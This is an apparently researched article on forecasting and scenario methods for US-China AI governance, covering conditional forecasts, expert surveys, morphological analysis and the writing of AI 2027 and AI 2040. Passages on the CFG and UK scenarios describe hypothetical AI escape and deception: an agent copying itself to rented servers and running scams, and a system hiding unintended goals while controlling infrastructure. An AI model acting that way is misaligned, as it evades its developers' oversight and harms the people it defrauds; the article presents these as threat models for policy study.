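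American policy has since taken forms that the workshop's questions did not cover. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the same month the government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was an export control, but it applied to models that Anthropic had never released openly.

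### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

The workshop's own numbers show how easy it is to misread a conditional forecast. API restrictions appear to lower the chance of self-improvement by 23 points, from 90% to 67%. But if API restrictions have a 7% chance and the pair of policies has a 5% chance, then five-sevenths of the worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. In those worlds the chance of self-improvement is 60%. For the average over all worlds with API restrictions to be 67%, the chance with API restrictions alone must be x, where

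(5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × x = 67%

so x is about 85%. API restrictions alone would then go with a fall of only about five points. Medians from a handful of people need not fit together this neatly, so the 85% is only illustrative. But someone who read the 23 points as the effect of API restrictions would be giving them credit for whatever else those worlds have in common, including a second policy and perhaps a more cautious government.

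The blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a treaty to cut carbon emissions that has no effect. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, emissions will be higher in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it. An accurate forecast would show this difference, and a careless reader would conclude that the treaty raises emissions.

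Statisticians write P(A | B) for the probability of A in worlds where B happens, and P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone intervenes to make B happen. Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself helps only a little, if at all.

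### A treaty that looks harmful

The same problem could arise with an AI treaty. In an example with invented numbers, a serious AI accident happens within the next few years in 400 of 1,000 possible worlds. The accident frightens governments, so half of these worlds adopt a treaty, compared with a tenth of the others. The accident is also a sign that AI is hard to control, so catastrophe is more likely in these worlds whatever governments do. The treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe in both groups, from 40% to 30% after an accident and from 10% to 5% otherwise.

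| Type of world | Number of worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, treaty | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Accident, no treaty | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| No accident, treaty | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| No accident, no treaty | 540 | 54 | 10% |

A forecaster who knows all this will put the chance of catastrophe at 63/260, or about 24%, if there is a treaty, and at 134/740, or about 18%, if there is not. The treaty lowers the risk in every world, but it seems to raise it by six percentage points because most worlds with a treaty are accident worlds and most worlds without one are not.

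The treaty can also look useless. If only a quarter of the worlds where an accident frightened people adopted a treaty, instead of half, the two forecasts would be 20.6% and 20.7%.

One correction is to ask about the treaty separately for worlds with and without a prior accident, then average the answers using the chance of an accident, which does not depend on the treaty:

- Risk with the treaty: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%
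- Risk without the treaty: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

The treaty lowers the risk by seven points. Another correction is to ask about an imposed treaty, such as one that governments adopt or reject by coin toss. Half of the worlds with an accident and half of those without one would then have a treaty, so the raw forecasts would be 15% with a treaty and 22% without.

Separating the worlds by whether an accident happened works here because the accident is the only thing that affects both the treaty and the risk. In reality, other things affect both. Governments that trust each other, or that have competent regulators, are probably more likely to sign a treaty and also more likely to avoid catastrophe without one, which would make a treaty look better than it is. It is hard to say in advance whether this bias is larger than the one from accidents. A forecaster also should not separate worlds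 by something the treaty itself changes, such as whether an accident happens after the signing, because preventing accidents may be how the treaty reduces the risk.

### Bets and randomised decisions

Some economists hope to get conditional forecasts from betting markets. In a conditional market, bets on an outcome count only if a government adopts a given policy, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed since 1999 that organisations use the prices in these markets to choose between policies, an approach he later called futarchy.

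Dynomight argues that letting a market make the decision does not ensure that its prices reflect the decision's causal effect. Another blogger, Bolton Bailey, tested this with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always landed heads, and otherwise always landed tails. People bet on heads for each coin. Bailey would reveal which kind of coin B it was a day before the market closed, and only bets on the coin with the higher closing price would count. Traders bid far more for coin B, although it was slightly less likely to land heads, because if it turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

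In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in such cases, but blames a particular sequence in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and someone then makes the decision. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade, announcing when the decision is due, and making it immediately after the prices settle. This seems reasonable for a company board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, but it fits an AI treaty badly, because negotiations can last for years and an accident or a discovery in the meantime may decide their outcome.

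Randomising would also solve the problem. In Dynomight's version, an official rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Otherwise, the market refunds all bets and the official decides freely. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the best-rated option can give forecasters a reason to misreport, and that they can be honest if every option keeps some chance of selection. But no government is likely to accept even a small chance of having to sign or reject a treaty at random.

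Forecasters can answer a hypothetical question about an imposed treaty, but nobody can score their answers against events. Even with ordinary conditional forecasts, only the forecast whose condition occurs can be scored. On Metaculus, 11 people gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The condition came true, so the platform annulled the 5% forecast, and no treaty followed. Forecasting organizers could still reward answers about imposed policies by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's median.

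### More careful questions

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) shows how experts can hold other factors fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the study's abstract, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

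The Institute then asked about safeguards, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections built into the models. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that these brought the experts' estimates back close to the baseline, and that models already had some of the dangerous capabilities. Comparing the 1.5% estimate with the estimate under safeguards is more informative than comparing worlds that happen to have safeguards with worlds that don't, because both estimates assume the same dangerous capabilities. The estimate under safeguards is still expert opinion about measures that nobody has tried against such models.

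In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. AI evaluators with access to every leading laboratory's code and research notes would estimate the chance of disasters if current plans continue. If the estimate was high enough, development would pause until the risk of resuming fell. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of how the risk would change under each policy matter more for decisions, but thinks they depend heavily on the policy's details. A forecast of danger under current plans can show that a government needs to act without showing which policy would reduce the danger.

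Abaluck also says that a usable question must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people it covers, and the part AI must play in causing the outcome. For example, forecasters could suppose that the United States and China ratify a treaty by 2030 that caps training compute and allows inspections, for reasons unrelated to any AI accident, and then estimate the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. They could then estimate the same chance supposing that the negotiations fail, also for reasons unrelated to any AI accident.

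### What experts want and what they expect

Even a well-designed conditional forecast does not show whether people want the policy. A Policy Delphi collects opinions about policy options and looks for disagreement, whereas an ordinary Delphi study tries to bring a panel closer to consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI rules, run from April to June 2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part; 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. They were mainly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and other non-profits, with hardly anyone from industry.

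In the first round, the experts rated the probability and desirability of statements about the future, each from 1 to 5, and explained their ratings. In the second round, they rated specific policy options. The researchers described the first round's general findings, but they wanted a wide range of views, so they did not ask anyone to revise an answer and they let new people join.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
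|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Strong global AI governance, through treaties or international bodies, exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar ways to take part in AI governance | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |

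These are average ratings, so 2.91 means slightly below "neutral" and does not translate into a percentage. The desirability ratings help explain why a policy seems unlikely. The experts considered global governance and severe restrictions on larger models about equally improbable, but 86% called global governance desirable, while only 48% said so of the restrictions and 24% called them undesirable. Supporters of restrictions would first have to convince people that they are a good idea, whereas supporters of global governance mostly have to persuade governments to act on a goal that few dispute, at least among experts like these.

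The panel rated ways to keep the EU's AI Act up to date, scoring adequate resources for enforcement authorities highest (4.44 out of 5) and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision, lowest (3.39). It firmly rejected industry self-regulation (1.95), though a panel with more people from industry might have rejected it less firmly. The panel reached no consensus on whether the EU should regulate computing power and chips directly (average 3.53). The ratings do not measure how much any option would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and several experts said they worried more about nearer-term harm to society.

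### Will there be an agreement?

For several years, forecasters on Metaculus have been predicting when the US and China will reach an agreement on AI. One question is when the two countries will have signed "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". Another, which opened in March 2024, is when they will be party to one. The forecasts below come from Metaculus' pages for these two questions and from its collection *Forecasting AI Futures*.

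| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Party to | Mid-2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | |

Both sets of forecasts fell during 2025. Each question had only about 20 to 25 forecasters, so a few people could have caused much of the change. Countries often sign treaties years before they ratify them, which would explain at least part of the gap between the two questions. Under the wording, a treaty requiring only some monitoring would count, so the chance of a verified slowdown should be lower than these figures. The participants in AI Pathways had given a 16% chance to a narrower agreement, a treaty by 2030 that requires mutual transparency about large training runs.

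In 2026, Brandt and Segal conducted a larger survey of foreign-policy specialists about AI governance in general for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June. The median forecast for 2035 was 29 on a scale from 0 (complete fragmentation) to 100 (common rules that all major countries follow and enforce). Respondents thought a US-China deal was the most likely starting point for a binding agreement among many countries. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% thought it would make little difference.

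The Council's summary of the survey reports that more than 70% of respondents consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. This claim is stronger than the survey supports, because respondents judged what an accident would do if it happened, not whether it was more likely than other triggers. Most of those who gave their background lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI.

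More coherent rules might still be inadequate. The 34 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. A plan that relies on a warning shot to produce a treaty therefore works only if the accident is survivable and happens early enough, and the response is strong enough.

Governments may act individually before they act together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against foreign access to Anthropic's models, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count because the models were already public. In July, 820 forecasters on a Metaculus question gave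 a 21% chance that the United States would adopt a federal AI safety law or executive order meeting the question's criteria in 2026, even though the president had signed an AI security order in June.

These public questions are about whether governments will act, and none covers how much a US-China agreement would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project has estimated the risk under each of *AI 2040*'s plans, but these estimates are one group's judgements, and the group recommends one of the plans.

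## Building scenario sets from combinations of uncertainties

Public forecasts cover whether the United States and China will sign an agreement on AI, but not how an agreement would combine with fast or slow AI progress, or with AI that proves easy or hard to control. Morphological analysis systematically lays out such combinations to produce candidate scenarios, but does not assign them probabilities.

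### How morphological analysis works

Analysts begin by choosing critical uncertainties, factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose future values are unknown. They define a few possible values for each, list every combination, and remove those that contain two inconsistent values. They then group the remaining combinations that describe similar futures, select a few groups that differ in instructive ways, and write a narrative for each.

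Suppose a team picks three uncertainties about the early 2030s: whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether the United States and China have a binding agreement to limit AI, and whether each country can reliably check what the other is doing. Each uncertainty has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. The team decides that no government would accept a binding limit without being able to check the other side, so it removes the combinations with an agreement but no verification.

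| | Progress | Agreement | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| 2 | Fast | Yes | No | Strike out |
| 3 | Fast | No | Yes | Keep |
| 4 | Fast | No | No | Keep |
| 5 | Slow | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| 6 | Slow | Yes | No | Strike out |
| 7 | Slow | No | Yes | Keep |
| 8 | Slow | No | No | Keep |

Six combinations remain. If the team thinks verification makes little difference when there is no agreement to verify, it can merge 3 with 4 and 7 with 8. That leaves four stories, with fast or slow progress and with or without an agreement. The team might drop slow progress without an agreement as the least instructive and write up the other three.

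The combinations are not equally likely, so counting them does not give the probability of an outcome. An agreement appears in half of the original eight combinations and a third of the remaining six, but its probability could differ from both. The rule that removed two combinations is also debatable. Governments have signed treaties that lack a verification system, including the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so another team might keep all eight.

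Analysts usually check pairs of values rather than whole combinations, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2^9 = 512 combinations but only 36 pairs of factors. Each pair of factors has four pairs of values, so there are 144 checks. Fifteen factors with three values each give more than 14 million combinations but only 945 checks. Ruling out one pair of yes-or-no values removes a quarter of all combinations.

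### The UK government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that officials built in 2023 and published in April 2025. For the original set, they worked with more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 2^5 = 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and removed the implausible combinations, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

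For the June 2026 update, the team made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. The team also rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Four of the five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones. The team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
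|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that people can easily access the best systems. Security covers both human control of AI and protection against its misuse. The scores are relative to what seems plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

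In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than expected. The United States and China still compete, and governments restrict trade in critical AI inputs, but strong cyber defences keep frequent attacks from escalating. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. The world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, conflict in East Asia limits the supply of chips, and Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems.

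Augmented Growth has the most cooperation. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, and most people keep their jobs. Earlier accidents and misuse have led allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, to adopt shared safety standards for the most capable systems. But compliance with wider international standards is partial, and countries increasingly suspect each other of evading them. The report gives cooperation a score of 5 in its text but about 4 in its description of the accompanying chart.

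Transformation Economy has equally capable AI but very little cooperation. Two American companies dominate the market, AI replaces many office workers, and other countries' access to the best systems sometimes depends on their political alignment. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the arms race is as tense as the Cold War. The leading system hides goals its developers never intended and controls critical infrastructure. No catastrophe occurs by 2030, but the scenario's outlook for the following decade includes a possible existential threat.

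The Government Office for Science defines the top score for cooperation as agreement on shared standards while strategic and military competition continues. This does not mean a binding limit on AI, so a verified slowdown like *AI 2040*'s Plan A would go beyond the top of the scale.

The set also contains no future with both very capable AI and strong cooperation. Take-Off and Augmented Growth differ on every score except adoption, so comparing them cannot show whether more cooperation or slower progress would have prevented the danger. According to the report's evidence review, more capable AI is a likely cause of an arms race, though it could also bring countries together. A government considering an agreement would want a scenario based on that second possibility.

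Estimating likelihoods was outside the project's scope. The Government Office for Science argues that scenarios are for situations in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. The five scenarios also overlap, because the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore could not be added together.

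The scenarios assume no policy response from the UK government, so that departments can add a policy and consider what it would change. Other governments do act. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies merge into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. One of the report's main findings is that AI could cause serious, potentially even existential, harm without government intervention. This is not a forecast of what will happen, because the scenarios leave out Britain's response.

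### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis to build the five scenarios it published in 2025. Its researchers started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. They dropped factors that matter mainly by influencing another factor, such as a public backlash, which would make an agreement more likely. They also dropped factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

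The researchers turned the nine remaining factors into yes-or-no statements:

- AI agents can reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A known method keeps AI's goals aligned with its developer's, even when people can no longer judge its work.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
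- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are available.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win an AI race.
- A multilateral AI safety agreement is in force.

CFG's definition of such an agreement requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to establish a binding framework that restricts the development of AI above a certain threshold of compute, risk or capability. The framework can ban such development altogether or reserve it for designated international companies.

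From the 512 possible combinations, the researchers excluded those with a US-China race but no automated AI research, because they thought AI would not become such a high national security priority unless it was improving very rapidly. They also excluded the combination of a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement. An American company a year ahead of everyone else would also be a year ahead of China. An international consortium could be the front-runner while American and Chinese companies stayed close, but that would require such an agreement.

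Together these two rules remove 176 combinations and leave 336. CFG describes two more rules, and applying all four leaves 210. The researchers then used their own judgement of which futures were distinct and relevant to policy to group the remaining combinations into about ten clusters. This clustering reduced the number about twentyfold, whereas the rules had cut it by a little more than half.

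CFG did not base every exclusion on consistency. It considered futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse plausible, but left them out because it thought stories about misuse were more useful to policymakers. The number of scenarios with serious misuse is therefore not evidence of how likely misuse is. The values printed next to this exclusion rule describe the opposite combination, which would confuse anyone trying to repeat the exercise.

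Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on drafts of the scenarios. The researchers had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought it might settle into a long standoff, so the study includes both outcomes. The five published scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, and each has two endings. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to them but chose to focus on the decisions that could lead to each future.

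### Where an agreement changes the story

An agreement matters most in CFG's Diplomacy scenario. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams, before its developer and the US government shut it down. The incident alarms the public and puts AI safety at the top of diplomatic agendas. In 2029 the United States and China agree to restrict the public release of more capable models and to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^27 computing operations. Both countries continue to develop AI internally.

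In the ending called Licensed utopia, researchers find a way to detect deception in AI systems, and six months later they announce a solution to AI scheming against its developers. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty under which only licensed and inspected companies may develop AI above a threshold. The countries review the threshold every year and can raise it by a large majority.

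In the other ending, Unstable pause, safety research falls behind. The newest models no longer reason in text that people can read, and the ban on releasing them prevents most outside researchers from studying them. In 2031 the United States allows a year-long pilot with its most advanced research agents, and China does the same within days. Both governments publicly call the pilots confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race.

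The two endings begin with the same US-China deal, so the deal alone cannot explain why one turns out better. In Licensed utopia, the technical breakthrough comes before the treaty, and the treaty mainly spreads and enforces methods that already work. The story therefore doesn't show whether a treaty could keep people safe if the technical problem remained unsolved.

In the Arms race scenario, China proposes a pause in military AI development in July 2028, but the United States refuses because nobody could reliably verify it. In the Hot war ending, China invades Taiwan a month later. In the Multipolar world ending, China blockades the island instead, and a nuclear standoff ends in a truce. China and the United States pause some military AI programmes, and outside auditors monitor the main data centres, but each side suspects the other of hiding facilities.

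CFG assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would initially grow 3.25-fold a year in both Diplomacy and Arms race. The two scenarios therefore differ mainly in their politics, which makes them easier to compare than Take-Off and Augmented Growth in the British set. However, the researchers wrote both outcomes based on what they and their reviewers found plausible, so the better outcome is not evidence that diplomacy works.

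### Rating the parts of a scenario

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (*Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence*, *Futures*, 2023) asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of the conditions for AI development from which scenarios are built.

Kyle Kilian's questionnaire, *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, divides the future of AI into dimensions and gives several conditions for each. One dimension is the AI paradigm, and its conditions are that current methods continue, new ones replace them, or developers combine the two. Respondents rated how plausible each condition was and then how much it would increase or decrease stability, safety or security. A worksheet by Kilian includes a future in which AI stays about as capable and general as it was at the time.

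The ratings let analysts arrange scenarios by likelihood and danger, as on an ordinary risk matrix but with many more dimensions. Kilian hoped this would draw attention to neglected risks, such as the gradual erosion of human decision-making and failures that cascade around the world. A scenario set chosen by vote could easily leave these risks out if voters focus on familiar dangers.

Ratings of separate conditions do not give the probability of a whole scenario. Suppose experts think that fast progress and a binding agreement each have a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, but it could be anywhere from zero, if they never occur together, to 30%, if they always do. Impact also depends on the combination, because fast progress may be far more dangerous without an agreement than with one. Kilian's ratings are therefore more useful for deciding which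 combinations to study than for calculating the overall risk of catastrophe.

### Who chooses the factors

Teams can reasonably choose different factors and end up with different scenarios. CFG dropped job losses as a factor because they follow from other factors, while the British team treated them as a separate uncertainty. CFG also distinguished AI that pursues the wrong goals from people who misuse AI, but the British team combined the two in its security score. A medium security score could therefore describe either obedient AI used by criminals or well-guarded AI with dangerous goals, which would require quite different agreements.

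The values can change as much as the factors. The predecessor of Take-Off in the 2023 set scored 4 for safety. In 2026 the team lowered this to 1, partly because it had merged the scenario with one about unpredictable AI. The merger sensibly avoided overlap, but it also removed a future in which AI was very capable and fairly safe while the world remained precarious.

The experts in such projects are rarely a representative sample. Ross and Ross (2026) point out in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that scenario builders usually rely on small, hand-picked groups, in which a majority or a few dominant people can determine the outcome. Organisers seldom record who disagreed and why.

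The British and CFG sets share some advisers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs advised on both, and CFG's reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. CFG also took the British government's use of morphological analysis as support for its choice of method. These sources are therefore not entirely independent evidence when they agree that a race is dangerous or that verification is hard.

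The scenario builders acknowledge much of this. CFG says that its expert group may lack some perspectives and that its process is a practical aid to decisions that may not be repeatable. It excluded people with direct industry affiliations to avoid commercial influence, so it heard less from those who build the systems. The Government Office for Science did consult industry, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and it encourages departments to adapt the scenarios. The health department, for instance, kept only the three scenarios that include advanced AI, because it mainly wanted to know how the health system would use such AI.

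These replies are fair for a tool meant to start a discussion, but less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether the set covers all the important routes to catastrophe. The British team lists several assumptions that could fail, including its expectation that more capable AI will usually lead to wider use. Readers can look for missing scenarios by changing one of these assumptions at a time. Both teams published their factors and rules, which makes this easier.

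### Degrees and the order of events

With yes-or-no values, very different situations can get the same value. CFG's definition of a multilateral safety agreement includes the treaty in Licensed utopia but excludes the 2029 deal between the United States and China, because that deal has only two parties and allows internal development to continue. The deal would get the same "no" as a complete absence of cooperation, and so would a treaty among 19 countries.

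A cut-off can also include unintended cases. CFG counts America's lead over China as narrow if it is less than a year. Taken literally, this includes a future in which China is ahead. The rule against combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead would then exclude a world in which there is no agreement and a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone else.

The values also don't record the order of events. CFG excluded a US-China race without automated AI research, yet in its Arms race story the American president launches a secret national project in 2026 because of AI's growing skill at hacking, and AI agents speed up research dramatically only later. In 2026, that world might have matched the excluded combination. The rule makes more sense when applied to the end of a scenario than to every year in it.

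CFG dealt with some of these problems when it wrote the narratives. It described each scenario period by period, so a deal can be partial or collapse after two years, and it used pairs of endings to show how small differences can grow. The British team's five-point scales represent degrees more directly. But six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations, too many for a panel to read one by one. The scores are also less precise than they look, since nobody can say exactly how much more cooperation a 3 represents than a 2.

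### Conflicts among three factors

Pairwise checks can miss a conflict that appears only when three values are combined. Under CFG's rule about front-runners, for example, a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and the absence of an agreement cannot all occur together, although any two of them can. Pairwise checks can also wrongly exclude two values that seem incompatible but that a third would reconcile.

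CFG responded by examining triplets as well as pairs and having experts review the resulting stories. But checking every triplet soon becomes impractical. Nine yes-or-no factors form 84 groups of three, each with eight possible sets of values, so a complete check would take 672 judgements, more than the 512 needed to review every full combination of the nine factors.

Ross and Ross use a more flexible method called cross-impact balance. Instead of declaring pairs possible or impossible, experts score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, from −3 to +3. For any scenario, the support for value l of factor j is

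θ(j, l) = sum over all other factors i of C(i → j)

where C(i → j) is the score that factor i's value in that scenario gives to value l. A scenario is consistent if every factor has the value with the most support, with ties allowed.

For example, suppose fast progress contributes −2 to an agreement and +2 to no agreement, because each country hopes to win the race. A serious accident contributes +3 to an agreement and −3 to no agreement. If both happen, an agreement totals +1 and no agreement totals −1, so an agreement fits. A team that had ruled out "fast progress with an agreement" as an inconsistent pair would have missed this future. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is close to the story of Diplomacy.

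Cross-impact balance covers all the factors at once, but each score concerns only two of them. If two conditions have a special effect together, someone has to add a rule for it. Ross and Ross also warn that a scenario can pass the test and still be hard to justify as a story.

### Simulating the experts

Ross and Ross's main proposal is to use AI to simulate the experts. They had a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulate a panel of five specialists who debated and then had to agree on every item. They tested this on Germany's energy transition up to 2050, not on the future of AI. The simulated specialists chose 15 factors with three values each and scored how the factors affect one another. Ross and Ross then used a computer to generate 10,000 possible pathways, randomly varying the scores to see which results were sensitive to errors. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders,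 chose one pathway for use in energy models.

Such a panel could make scenario work much cheaper and cut it from months to days. Speed matters for AI because a set of scenarios can become outdated while its builders are still collecting comments. A panel could also help with the problem of who chooses the factors, because researchers could repeat the exercise with different panels and see which scenarios keep appearing. The transcripts, more than 250,000 words long, record disagreements that a human workshop might never write down.

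But because one model plays all five experts, they may share the same mistakes, and a lively argument between them could make a conclusion seem better tested than it is. Ross and Ross suggest that a different model could play each expert, which might help if the models' errors differ. Prompt writers also keep a good deal of influence. In the German example, they told the stakeholder panel to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and it chose one that did.

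## Writing detailed scenarios and testing them in exercises

A combination of factors, such as fast AI progress without an agreement, describes the world at one moment. A narrative scenario adds dates and causes, so its writers must explain how each situation led to the next. Some writers also ask people to act out part of the story, to see whether the players make the choices the writers expected.

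### Writing AI 2027

Eli Lifland wrote a first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the whole story and started over. They drew on trend extrapolations, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act as governments and companies.

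Writing a scenario in chronological order makes it harder to choose an ending first and invent events that lead to it, but writers still bring their expectations to it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the work began.

A scenario that uses the most likely event at every point will contain too few surprises, so the *AI 2027* writers could not write theirs that way. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very surprising happens. The best guess for any one month is that nothing surprising happens, but the chance of at least one surprise in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still had too few surprises.

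The writers chose what they considered most likely on the most important matters, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. Elsewhere they picked one specific possibility, knowing it would probably be wrong. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

The writers finished the disastrous ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. The two stories diverge when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The committee has seen signs of misalignment, and a Chinese rival is a few months behind. Lifland says the second ending helped the writers see what success would depend on, and kept readers from thinking the writers were certain of disaster.

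The group spent a while trying to write a better version, in which people had much longer to make the AI safe, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. In the published version, a delay of a few months happens to be enough. The failed drafts are weak evidence that no such assumptions exist, since other writers might have found some, but the group learned from them which problem its next scenario had to solve.

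### What AI 2040 added

The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on that next scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends a political response instead of predicting one. The story branches in 2029, when the United States has five possible responses: a verified international slowdown (Plan A), sabotage of rivals (B), using part of a lead to work on safety (C), a race (D) or an indefinite halt (S). The narrative follows Plan A. Because all five plans start from the same situation, a reader can compare policies with AI capability held constant, a comparison the British government's scenarios do not allow. The project also published supplements on subjects including verification, covert projects, the possible decline of the deal, computing power, economic growth and the speed of takeoff.

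In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits the earlier scenario's supplements with turning it from a "cool story" into a researched contribution to debate. Lifland's account supports this only partly. The team did much of the compute forecast early and used its figures in the story. It made the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story's dates by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. Those later forecasts affected the spacing between milestones, but they mainly explained the writers' reasoning, so they are not independent confirmation of the story's dates.

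### Turning assumptions into dates

The AI Futures Model, which the group released around the end of 2025, connects assumptions to dates more directly. It begins with the automation of coding. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecaster estimates how quickly this horizon doubles and how long it must become before AI can take over coding. The group calls that milestone the Automated Coder, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

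The model then estimates how much AI speeds up research, first by writing code and later by choosing better experiments, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows that research. The calculation continues to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence. Because the inputs are uncertain, forecasters enter ranges for them and get a range of dates.

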